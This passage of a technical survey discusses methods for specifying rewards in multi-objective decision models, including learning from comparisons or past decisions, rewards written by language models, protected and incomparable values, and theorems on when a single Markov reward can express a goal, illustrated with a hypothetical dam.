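Scripts acted as the teachers in four simulated tasks. In the running-robot task, one teacher's answers favoured speed and the other's favoured saving energy. Each teacher gave 3,900 answers by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly larger than PbMORL's on one task (3.67 million against 2.27 million) and about level on the other three. The correlation between how the learned and true rewards ranked whole runs was 0.90 for the running robot and 0.86 for a hopping one, but only 0.35 for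 a robot arm closing a drawer.

In a small test, the researchers themselves acted as teachers. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under half an hour, one preferring fast movement and the other calm movement. This shows that people can do the task, but not that people outside the team would give equally useful answers.

Few residents could apply a weight of exactly 62 per cent to speed when judging options, although a script can be programmed to do so. Adikari and colleagues gave their human teachers a short written instruction instead of weights, and they report that the method still finds good compromises when it ignores stated weights. Swing weighting is quicker for a dam with three known attributes. Hundreds of comparisons make more sense when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a smooth way of walking, but can't describe it with attributes.

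Chatbot developers commonly fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The model usually gives each answer a single score, so if one reader likes short answers and another likes thorough ones, their choices have opposite effects on that score. Some reward models score attributes such as helpfulness, accuracy and length separately and then combine the scores, often in a weighted sum. The developer can then change the weight on length without collecting new comparisons, but someone still has to choose the weight.

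### Inferring goals from past decisions

A dam manager's record of water releases can go back decades, and using it takes none of the residents' time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward under which the recorded decisions are the best available. The program starts with a guess at the weights and computes the policy they imply. It then compares how often the policy and the manager take each action in each state. If the policy releases less water in dry summers than the manager did, the program raises the weights that favour summer releases. It repeats these steps until the policy's decisions match the manager's.

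*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn what each value means and behaviour to learn how much weight each agent gives it. In a firefighting simulation, the program first learned from 10,000 comparisons, each of which included how much better one run was than the other. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. The conditions were ideal because the firefighters acted on fixed weights and the program had their exact policies instead of a sample of their decisions.

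Real managers also act out of habit and under constraints, and a program can mistake both for preferences. Suppose the manager of the invented dam has always followed policy B. If the program treats A as the alternative and uses straight value curves, it will infer that the full range of farm income matters at least a third more than the full range of fish. But suppose a contract guaranteed farmers $10 million a year, which ruled out A and left C as the real alternative. Choosing B over C then implies the opposite, that the full range of fish matters at least a third more than the full range of farm income.

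Habit and mistaken beliefs cause a similar error. A manager who copies a predecessor's release schedule, or who releases water early because they wrongly believe spring floods are common, appears to want whatever results follow. Before using the records, an analyst should find out which options the law, the contracts and the equipment allowed, and what the manager expected to happen. Most of this information has to come from interviews, which reduces the effort saved by using records.

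### When several rewards fit the same answers

Even perfect decisions by a person with no constraints may not reveal the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this in their second simulation, in which drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and cared about fuel, comfort and travel time. One driver gave fuel, comfort and time weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Its routes were still as good as the driver's own, and its reward predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random routes. Fast roads also saved fuel in this network, so the program could not tell whether a driver who chose them wanted to save time or fuel.

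The error hardly matters as long as the roads stay the same. But suppose the city opens a slow road that is just as comfortable and saves four units of fuel for each unit of time it adds, on the scales of the simulation. The inferred weights favour the new road, because 4 × 0.15 is more than 0.45. The driver, who doesn't care about fuel, would never take it. Planners often want a reward so that they can evaluate options nobody has tried, and the inferred weights are least reliable for those options.

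Some other differences between rewards are harmless. Let Φ be any score for the state of the system, such as points for a full lake, and suppose a modeller changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each month's bonus cancels against the next month's charge. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. The two rewards can look very different month by month, but the same policy is always optimal under both, so they cannot be distinguished from any record of good decisions.

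The overall size of the weights is also hard to determine. Doubling them all leaves every ranking unchanged, so choices made without error can't reveal it. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size from how much a person's answers vary, which makes a decisive person look like one with strong feelings. This is harmless when the model is used for one person, but it can distort the result when an analyst adds up several people's utilities.

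Comparisons have an advantage over records here because the analyst can design them. A question about a slow road that saves fuel would have distinguished the two motives. EARS creates similar questions by drawing each attribute independently, so attributes that always move together in practice can vary separately. If doubt remains, the analyst can compute the best policy under several sets of weights that fit the answers, and ask another question only if those policies differ.

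### Goals written in plain language

People can also describe what they want in a sentence and have a language model write the reward. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that this is making hand-written rewards obsolete. Their main evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. But Eureka had a numerical measure of success for each task, so nobody had to decide how much one person's interests count against another's.

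A harder test comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health advice to pregnant women and new mothers through automated phone messages. Its health workers can phone only a few of them each week to encourage them to keep listening. A decision model chooses whom to call, and its standard reward gives one point for every mother who is listening. But staff sometimes want to favour a particular group, such as older mothers or those with low incomes.

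In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave such goals to Google's Gemini Pro, along with a list of the mothers' recorded characteristics. Gemini wrote and revised rewards in a loop like those described in the first section. After each round of simulated calls, a program reported which groups had benefited, and Gemini picked the best candidate reward as the starting point for new ones.

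The researchers tested 16 goals in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. They scored each reward on a scale where 0 is the result of calling mothers at random and 1 is the result of using a reward the researchers wrote themselves. The standard reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first rewards 0.87 and its revised rewards 0.93.

In one printed example, the goal was to favour the oldest mothers. The researchers' reward gave 2.1 points for a listener in the oldest group and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One first attempt by the language model used 1.0 and 0.6, and a revised one used 1.2 and 1.0. Both favoured the right group, but the written goal didn't specify how strongly to favour it. Vague wording caused a different error in a goal about "technically challenged" mothers. The researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but the language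 model's first attempt also included mothers who could not read and those who took calls in the evening.

Goals that name two groups are harder still. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the method of Behari and colleagues sometimes favoured one group heavily, and sometimes picked a reward when another candidate was better for both. In its method, the language model still writes the candidate rewards but no longer chooses between them. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the goal, and the staff choose the rule for combining the scores, such as the highest total or the best result for the worse-off group.

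In simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, letting the separate program choose raised the favoured groups' listening by a combined 13.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent when the language model chose. Verma and colleagues then asked both systems to avoid side effects on other groups. Adding this request to the language model's prompt eliminated the favoured groups' gain and barely reduced the side effects. When the separate program included the request as another score, the side effects fell by about two-thirds and the gain rose to 15.4 per cent.

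Non-profits often can't send sensitive data to a company's model, and repeated rounds of simulation take a lot of computing. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an open model to write rewards for ARMMAN's goals. Another language model judged which of two candidate rewards fitted each goal better. Its judgements were unreliable because it had to predict the policy that each reward would produce.

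The training method allows for this by assuming that each judgement is wrong, within limits, in the worst direction for training. At one setting, a judged probability of 50 per cent could be anything from 40 to 60, and one of 90 per cent could be from 84 to 96. In simulation, the results were comparable to those of Behari and colleagues, at a much lower running cost.

More detailed instructions may not solve the problem. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3, even an extremely specific description of the true reward often produced a reward no better than one produced without any description. This seems to conflict with the score of 0.93 for ARMMAN, but the tasks may explain the difference. The ARMMAN rewards mostly added points for belonging to a group, whereas the rewards for insulin doses and lockdowns were more complicated.

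When a written goal leaves something out, the resulting reward may reflect the language model's own tendencies. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 language models as allocators of work in a simulated community. Most favoured total output even when this caused severe inequality, and pressure from others or a limit on answer length easily changed their choices. The models were allocating work, not writing rewards, but a town that asked for "a good outcome for farmers" would have reason to check how the resulting reward treated the smallest farms.

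A reward written from a request can also neglect the system's original objective. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) raises this objection to language-written rewards in general, because the program then optimises only the stated preferences. At ARMMAN, a reward written to favour one group could lower the total number of mothers listening. *VORTEX* (2025) keeps the original objective and has a language model add to it step by step, with a proof that the process converges to a policy on the Pareto front. No objective can then be improved without worsening another, but policies A, B and C are all on the dam's Pareto front, so the proof doesn't determine which of them the town would want.

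Reservoir researchers have begun to use written preferences too. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model to read weather forecasts, regulations and stakeholders' requests and adjust the rewards for a network of reservoirs whose four objectives are safety, supply, ecology and efficiency. The researchers report a 68 per cent faster response to floods, but this doesn't show whether the stakeholders would accept the adjustments.

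In EARS, language models first discuss the task and propose a short list of measurable attributes, which they write as code. Comparisons then set the weights. This would suit the dam because residents could correct the list before answering any questions, and their own choices, rather than a language model's interpretation of a sentence, would decide how much income the town gives up for fish.

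## Values that people will not trade or cannot compare

The methods so far depend on answers to questions such as how many fish a resident would give up for $5 million of farm income. Some people reply that they can't say, and their reasons differ. One resident may have a firm preference against the trade because they think no sum of money could justify wiping out the fish. Another may have a gap in their preferences: they have thought hard about both outcomes and found neither better, but don't regard them as equally good. A third may not yet have worked out what either outcome would be like, and so needs more information or time.

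Follow-up questions help tell these cases apart. If the analyst asks whether any benefit would be large enough, a person who refuses the trade will say no. A week to think, or photographs of the river at each fish level, may help someone who hasn't made up their mind. If a resident still can't choose, the analyst can add $500,000 to one outcome. A person who regarded the two outcomes as equal will now pick the improved one, but a person who can't compare them still won't. Difficulty with a comparison is weak evidence that a person can't make it. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites evidence that people often judge difficult comparisons consistently, and describes those who reject a trade on moral grounds as unwilling rather than unable to make it.

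### Refusing to trade

Psychologists call a value *protected* if a person says that no benefit could justify giving it up. Such answers can make a calculation useless, because if one resident puts an infinite price on the fish, the average price is infinite whatever everyone else says.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firm these refusals are. They read 13 actions to 50 students, who on average called 57 per cent of them unacceptable however great the benefits. Thirty-six per cent rejected a dam that threatened many fish with extinction, and 58 per cent rejected cutting down an old-growth forest. When the interviewer then asked for counterexamples, 72 per cent of the students who had rejected the dam could think of a benefit that would justify it. But across all the actions, thinking of a counterexample led students to change their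 answer only 23 per cent of the time. In a later online experiment, one group considered counterexamples for half the items. Refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed the same on the others.

People were more likely to relax a refusal when the risk of harm was lower. In another experiment, 49 people judged a genetically engineered wheat that could cause harm, such as driving a wild plant extinct. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, people who had said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm still approved it 43 per cent of the time. At a 1 in 10 chance of harm, they approved it 8 per cent of the time. People who had not set that condition approved it 86 and 34 per cent of the time, respectively. In a final experiment, the amount of harm also mattered, about as much to people with protected values as to others.

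Baron and Leshner call these values "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest measuring trade-offs at tiny risks or amounts, then extrapolating to larger ones. But people may treat a tiny risk as no risk, and a decision model repeats its choices, so small risks add up. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a species each month becomes a 21 per cent chance over 240 monthly decisions. An analyst should therefore describe the risk over the whole life of the plan. Some refusals also persist under questioning. Econlib, summarising work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports that about 60 per cent of people still opposed markets in organs and babies after researchers had answered their usual objections, such as unfairness to the poor.

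Many people refuse a trade because they object to an action rather than to its results. Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that protected values are absolute rules about actions. Consistent with this, Ritov and Baron found in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with letting it happen. Baron and Leshner asked participants whether to open a dam for a month each year, which would save 20 species of fish but destroy 2 others downstream. Somebody who objects to destroying any species may refuse, even though refusing loses more species. Tanner and Medin found the opposite tendency in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, where people with protected values about the environment more often felt obliged to act. The analyst therefore has to ask whether a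 person's rule forbids an action or requires one. If people object to an action, as the Zuni objected to killing trout at Glen Canyon, the model needs a penalty or a ban on that action, because a reward based only on the number of fish would leave out their objection.

Even asking about a trade can cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a *taboo trade-off* as one that sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, and a *tragic trade-off* as one between two sacred values. They gave 228 people a story about a hospital director. In one version, the director could either pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a boy or spend the money on the hospital. In another, two boys needed the only available liver.

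Readers rated their outrage from 1 to 7. A director who quickly chose Johnny over the money drew an average rating of 1.51, one who chose Johnny after long thought drew 3.43, and one who chose the hospital after long thought drew 5.71. When the choice was between two boys, long thought lowered average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. So a town that carefully weighs the last sturgeon against farm revenue may anger people even if it then saves the sturgeon.

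Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. Daw, Coulthard and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating taboo trade-offs in ecosystems services and human well-being*, applied this idea to a small fishery in Kenya. The Nereus Program's *William Cheung on "taboo tradeoffs" in tropical fisheries* explains that rewording a trade-off doesn't resolve the conflict, but may help people discuss it instead of ignoring it. At the dam, an analyst could compare the fish with families' livelihoods instead of with dollars. This is honest if the lost income would put farms out of business, but manipulative if it would only reduce the profits of a few large ones.

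### Being unable to compare

Adding $500,000 to one outcome is a practical version of the *small-improvement argument*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The original legal career is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the musical one.

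Saying that two values cannot be compared is a stronger claim than saying that they have no common unit. Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that people can rank things without a unit for measuring the gap between them. For example, a resident may believe that nobody can put a price on a river and still be sure that policy A is better than policy C.

Philosophers dispute what the argument proves. Some reply that one career is better but the person doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, argue that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it may have borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that none of the three usual relations holds but argues that the options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being *on a par*.

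Chang's main example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable to him. Chang assumes that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Andersson objects to that assumption in *Parity and Comparability*. Anyone who believes in incomparability will expect it to begin somewhere in the series, so the assumption comes close to taking the conclusion for granted.

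An economist may consider the debate pointless, because the manager has to adopt some policy. Choosing A over C costs farmers $14 million a year and saves 70 thousand fish, so the town has apparently valued each fish at $200 a year or more. Baron and Leshner mention a familiar version of this argument, that people who say they would never trade life for money still cross a busy street to collect $1,000.

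The reply shows that refusing to name a rate does not avoid the trade. It also gives agencies a good reason to compare their own decisions. An agency that spends $200 a year per fish on one river and turns down fish at $50 on another could have had more fish for the same money. But a single choice doesn't show that a person has a stable rate. Someone who can't compare A and C may pick A today but could as easily have picked C, and a $500,000 bonus might not have affected the choice. People who act against a value may also regret doing so rather than give up the value.

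Gaps in preferences can leave people worse off, though. Suppose a resident has policy C with an extra $500,000, agrees to swap it for A, and then swaps A for plain C. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the resident ends up $500,000 worse off. To avoid this, the resident has to remember which options they gave up and refuse anything worse than those.

### Limits and strict priorities

The simplest way to represent a refusal to trade is a *hard constraint*, which excludes every policy that crosses a limit. If the town requires at least 40 thousand fish and otherwise maximises farm income, the model rejects C and recommends B. This rule makes 39 thousand fish unacceptable however high the farm income. It also gives no value to an increase from 41 thousand to 100 thousand fish, unless the score includes fish.

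A limit still implies a price. If the town raises it from 50 to 51 thousand fish, B no longer meets it and the recommendation switches to A, which costs farmers $6 million a year. People should see such figures before they set the limit. It may also be impossible to meet several limits at once. For example, none of the three policies yields both 60 thousand fish and $8 million. The Delaware Bay case below includes a limit of this kind on the crab harvest.

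*Lexicographic priority* ranks policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break exact ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If fish come first, a policy E that gives one more fish than A ranks above A, even if E gives no farm income and no days on the lake.

| Policy | Adult fish | Farm income ($ million a year) | Lake access (days a year) |
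|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 4 | 80 |
| E | 90,001 | 0 | 0 |

Strict priority ranks E first, so the town gives up all its farm income and access to the lake for one fish. In a model with uncertain outcomes, almost every action slightly changes the expected number of fish, so exact ties are rare and the lower priorities stop mattering. If the modeller estimates the expected numbers by simulation, random error will often determine the ranking.

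Ignoring small differences can also make a ranking circular. Suppose the town ignores any gap of up to 10 thousand fish and compares three policies, one with 90 thousand fish and $4 million in income, one with 82 thousand and $6 million, and one with 74 thousand and $8 million. The second beats the first on income, and the third beats the second on income, but the first beats the third on fish. A rule that gives fish priority only up to a threshold, and allows trade-offs above it, avoids this problem. It is probably also closer to what most people mean, given how many of Baron and Leshner's subjects could imagine exceptions.

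### Lexicographic rewards over many steps

Strict priority violates *continuity*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for gambles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be as good as B. A person who puts avoiding extinction above everything else will reject any gamble that includes extinction, however small the chance. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity still have a utility function, whose values are lists of numbers compared in order of priority.

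Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended this to Markov decision processes. In the simplest case, there is one kind of disaster, and any chance of it is worse than any safe outcome. Two numbers are then enough. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the model uses the second only when the first is tied. The second number builds up step by step:

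second number now = (1 − probability of a later disaster) × this month's reward + γ × second number from next month on

If the chance of a later disaster is 10 per cent, a reward of 5 this month counts as 4.5, because a disaster cancels the earlier rewards as well. As long as later rewards are discounted, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state and always takes the same action in a given state, as in ordinary decision processes with a single reward.

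When a decision process constrains only an average, the best choice can be a lottery that risks a bad result. Suppose a town requires an average of at least 60 thousand fish in its river and wants as much income as possible. Of three policies, only A meets the requirement, with 90 thousand fish and $4 million. Policy C leaves 20 thousand fish and earns $18 million. If the manager draws lots once, choosing A with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7, the average is exactly 60 thousand fish and $10 million, so the lottery meets the requirement and earns more than A on average. But the river has a 3 in 7 chance of ending up with 20 thousand fish, which people who asked for a limit are unlikely to accept. They may prefer a limit on the probability of a bad result.

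The best action can also depend on where the system started. If the town allows a 5 per cent chance of collapse over 20 years, a manager who starts with a full lake may use little of that allowance in the early years and can take more risk later. A manager who starts in a drought may have to be more careful in the same later state. Shakerinava and colleagues trace these differences to the axioms. Strict priority violates only continuity, while constraints also violate *independence*, which requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which is better.

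A third approach subtracts a penalty for risk from the ordinary reward. In their example of travelling past a dangerous area, strict priority selects the long, safe route, while the penalty allows some danger in exchange for a shorter route. A constraint can produce either route, depending on the limit. They acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, which may be uncommon. Strict priority also ranks every pair of options, so it can represent a refusal to trade but not an inability to compare.

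### A range of utility functions

A model can represent gaps in a person's preferences by using several utility functions. One option counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Robert Aumann started this line of work in 1962 by dropping *completeness*, the axiom that a person can rank any two options. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that, under a technical condition on the outcomes, such a set of functions exists for any preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms, and that the set is essentially unique.

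Suppose a resident can only narrow the weight on fish to between 0.3 and 0.5, and the rest is split three to two between farm income and lake access. If the value curves are straight, checking both ends of the range is enough.

| Policy | Score if fish weigh 0.3 | Score if fish weigh 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| C with an extra $500,000 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

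A and C are incomparable because each is better at one end of the weight range. The extra $500,000 improves C at both ends but doesn't make it better than A at a weight of 0.5. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. C would need 24 thousand more fish to match A at that weight, and with any more than that it would be better than A under every weight in the range.

The drawback is that the model may return several policies, and people then have to choose between them. The range alone also doesn't show whether the resident has no exact weight or has one that the analyst doesn't know. More questions will narrow the range if an exact weight exists, but may only force arbitrary answers if it doesn't.

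### A model with four possible answers

Programs that learn rewards from comparisons usually discard pairs that people can't rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use them as evidence of conflict between objectives. A person compares two runs of a system and answers "better", "worse", "equal" or "incomparable". The model assumes that each run has a separate utility for each objective. Let δ be the list of differences between the two runs, one entry per objective. Each answer then gets a score:

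better: half the sum of the entries of δ

worse: minus half the sum of the entries of δ

equal: α

incomparable: c × spread + β

The spread is the square root of the sum of squared distances of the entries from their average. It is large when one run is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. The constants α and β set how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and c sets how strongly conflict affects these answers. To get the probability of an answer, the model raises e to the power of that answer's score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all four answers. With one objective and no "equal" or "incomparable" answers, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

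The next table applies the formula to fish and farm income only, with each utility running from 0 to 10, α = 1, β = 0 and c = 0.57. The poor policy gives 10,000 fish and $3 million in farm income.

| Comparison | δ (fish, income) | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with the poor policy | 4, 3.5 | 91% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| B with D | 0.5, 0.5 | 28% | 10% | 46% | 17% |
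| A with B | 4, −3 | 8% | 3% | 12% | 77% |
| A with C | 7, −7 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

The program fits the utilities by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded answer. If the loss is *convex* (bowl-shaped), any method that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable formula has a convex loss for all four answers. A suitable formula must make "incomparable" the most probable answer when one run is far better on fish and far worse on income, and also when the advantages are reversed. Halfway between these cases, the two runs are the same, so "equal" must be the most probable answer. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, but in the example the loss for "incomparable" rises from 0.02 when δ is (7, −7) to 1.74 at (0, 0), then falls back to 0.02 at (−7,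 7).

A program can therefore get stuck on a fit that is only locally optimal. The bound on its error includes a term that depends on how often people answer "incomparable", and more data doesn't remove that term. For two objectives, the researchers can compute the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three open.

Fitting the model to enough varied comparisons recovers the sum of the utilities for any number of objectives. With two objectives, it also recovers each utility, except that it doesn't determine which one is for fish and which is for income, or the overall size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities predict the same answers, so even perfect data can't identify the right one. For example, suppose one run is 3 points better on fish and the same on income and lake access, so δ is (3, 0, 0).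 Another possible set of utilities gives δ = (−1, 2, 2). Both have a sum of 3 and the same spread, so the model gives the same probabilities, although only the second involves a conflict.

The policy with the highest total utility can still be recovered. For other weights, the guarantees depend on how far the weights are from equal. With three objectives and perfect data, every policy that is best under fairly equal weights on the learned objectives, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lies on the true Pareto front. More extreme weights can give policies that are only approximately Pareto optimal. With four or more objectives, no value of c both meets the basic requirements and ensures that the model favours "better" over "incomparable" whenever one run is better on every objective.

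The paper illustrates its theory on a small grid world and assumes that "incomparable" always reflects a conflict between objectives. In a real survey, people who refuse to trade or don't understand the question may give the same answer, so each "incomparable" needs a follow-up question about the reason. At the dam, the objectives are already named and measured, and asking about each one separately would avoid much of the ambiguity.

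## Turning a utility function into rewards over time

A utility function can score a whole twenty-year history of the river, but a decision model assigns a reward at each monthly step. The total of those rewards must rank histories in the same order as the utility function. For some reasonable utility functions, no such rewards exist unless the model also includes a record of the past.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a modeller can make each step's reward equal to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the right total, but each one can depend on everything that came before. Suppose the town judges a history by whichever has done worse, fish or farms, so that u = min(total fish points, total income points). A year that adds one fish point is worth 1 if farms are ahead and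 nothing if fish are already ahead, even when the lake and the river are in the same state both times. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, so it can't make this distinction.

Bent value curves cause this trouble only when people apply the curve to the whole period rather than to each year. Under the resident's bent curve, a river that alternates between 20 thousand and 80 thousand fish scores 0.1 in bad years and 0.96 in good ones, an average of 0.53. The same curve applied to the average population, 50 thousand, gives 0.9. If the resident fears the bad years themselves, the first calculation is right, and the modeller can use the yearly score as a reward. Even the multiplicative formula works as a yearly reward. But adding up yearly scores assumes that people don't mind how good and bad years are grouped, which was part of Bell's difficulty with time.

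### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences it fits. They start from a person's ranking of gambles over finite histories, and count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, the ranking always places it at least as high. They prove that a Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces the ranking if and only if five conditions hold. The proof also has a computer-checked version. The first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the fifth concerns time.

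| Condition | What it requires of the manager | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Rank any two gambles, or call them equally good | Refusing to compare fish with farms |
| Transitivity | Have no circular rankings | Ignoring every gap below 10 thousand fish |
| Independence | Keep the same ranking when the same third prospect is mixed into both gambles | A minimum for the average number of fish |
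| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, find some gamble between A and C as good as B | Putting extinction before everything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Let an extra month at the start rescale the gap between two futures, by a factor that depends only on that month | Wanting this month's choice to differ from last month's |

The previous section's limit, an average of at least 60 thousand fish, can lead to preferences that violate independence. Policy A (90 thousand fish, $4 million) is preferred to policy C (20 thousand, $18 million) because only A meets the limit. If each policy is instead given a one-in-four chance, with A as the result otherwise, the first gamble is still A. The second averages 72.5 thousand fish and $7.5 million, so it meets the limit, earns more than A and is preferred. The ranking has reversed, although both policies were mixed with A in the same proportion.

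In terms of utility, the fifth condition is

u(month, then future A) − u(month, then future B) = γ(month) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(month) lies between 0 and 1. Events in May can make the rest of the year matter less, but they can't reverse which of two futures is better. Imagine that the town wants exactly one of two creeks open to anglers and doesn't care which. If the manager closed the north creek in May, opening the south creek in June is better than closing it. If the manager left the north creek open, closing the south one is better. No Markov reward for the June decision fits both cases. Recording in the state whether the north creek is open solves the problem.

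Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach nearly the same result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, using a condition that is easier to explain to a manager. This condition is that the past should not affect how you rank two futures that start from the same state. Preferences that meet it and the first four conditions need only two numbers for each step, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. If the condition fails, the modeller may need a separate number for every possible history. An analyst can test it by describing two plans for the next decade and asking the manager whether the choice between them would change if the last decade had gone differently.

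Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to meet all five conditions, and should first ask whether that is appropriate. The result also depends on a particular way of comparing policies, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call natural but only one choice among others. This method can rank one policy above another for its eventual results, however long the ranking switches back and forth first, and townspeople may not be willing to wait that long.

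### Averaging before or after the utility function

Rain makes the results of any policy uncertain, so the model has to average over possible runs. It can average the results and then apply the utility function (*scalarised expected returns*), or apply the utility function to each run and then average the scores (*expected scalarised returns*). The two are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, but they can lead to different policies when it is u = min(fish, income), with both objectives scored from 0 to 1.

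| Policy | Average result | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) for certain | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The gamble scores higher under the first criterion, although every run of it leaves either the fish or the farms with nothing. Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to explain how to choose between the criteria. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the commuter should maximise the utility of the average. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed by itself, so the commuter should maximise average utility. They also apply average utility to medical treatment, because a patient may get only one attempt.

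A river also gets only one run, so the utility of the average would make more sense for a ministry with hundreds of similar reservoirs, where good fish years in some places offset bad ones in others. This works only if conditions at the reservoirs vary independently, because a drought that hits all of them together leaves no good years to offset the bad ones. Modellers should check which criterion their software uses, because Hayes and colleagues report that most multi-objective research optimises the utility of the average.

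The two criteria also violate different conditions. Average utility satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by construction, but it generally violates the condition about time when utility is a curved function of the totals. The utility of the average can violate independence. For example, a policy certain to give (1, 0) and one certain to give (0, 1) both score 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.5.

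### Why only a weighted sum will do

That coin toss is a small case of a general theorem. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider goals that rank policies by applying some rule to their average discounted totals on several objectives. They prove that if any single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order, with the same states, actions and discount factor, then a fixed weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce.

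The proof starts by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. To get the policy's average total for any reward, we multiply each count by the reward for that state and action and add up the results, so the total is linear in the counts. Suppose that some single reward R ranks policies correctly. Two policies with the same average totals for fish and income must tie under the goal, and so must tie on R. A change in the counts that does not change the fish and income totals therefore does not change the R total either. Since the R total is linear in the counts and can change only when the fish or income total changes, it must be a weighted sum of the two, plus perhaps a constant. Randomised policies matter because they allow small changes in the counts in every direction possible in the river model. Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's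 utilities, which a later section covers, has a similar form.

A coin toss between two tied policies is enough to show that max-min goals conflict with any single reward. A single reward gives the toss the same average score as the two policies, but the max-min rule ranks the toss higher. Under a threshold rule, a policy might pass if it averages at least 40 thousand fish. Policy B passes with 50 thousand and C fails with 20 thousand. A coin toss between them averages 35 thousand and fails, so the rule ties it with C, but a single reward would have to place it halfway between B and C. The theorem also rules out lexicographic priorities.

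The exceptions are cases where the rule reduces to a simpler objective. If every policy meets a fish limit and the town otherwise wants income, a reward for income is enough. If fish do worse than farms under every policy, max-min is equivalent to a reward for fish.

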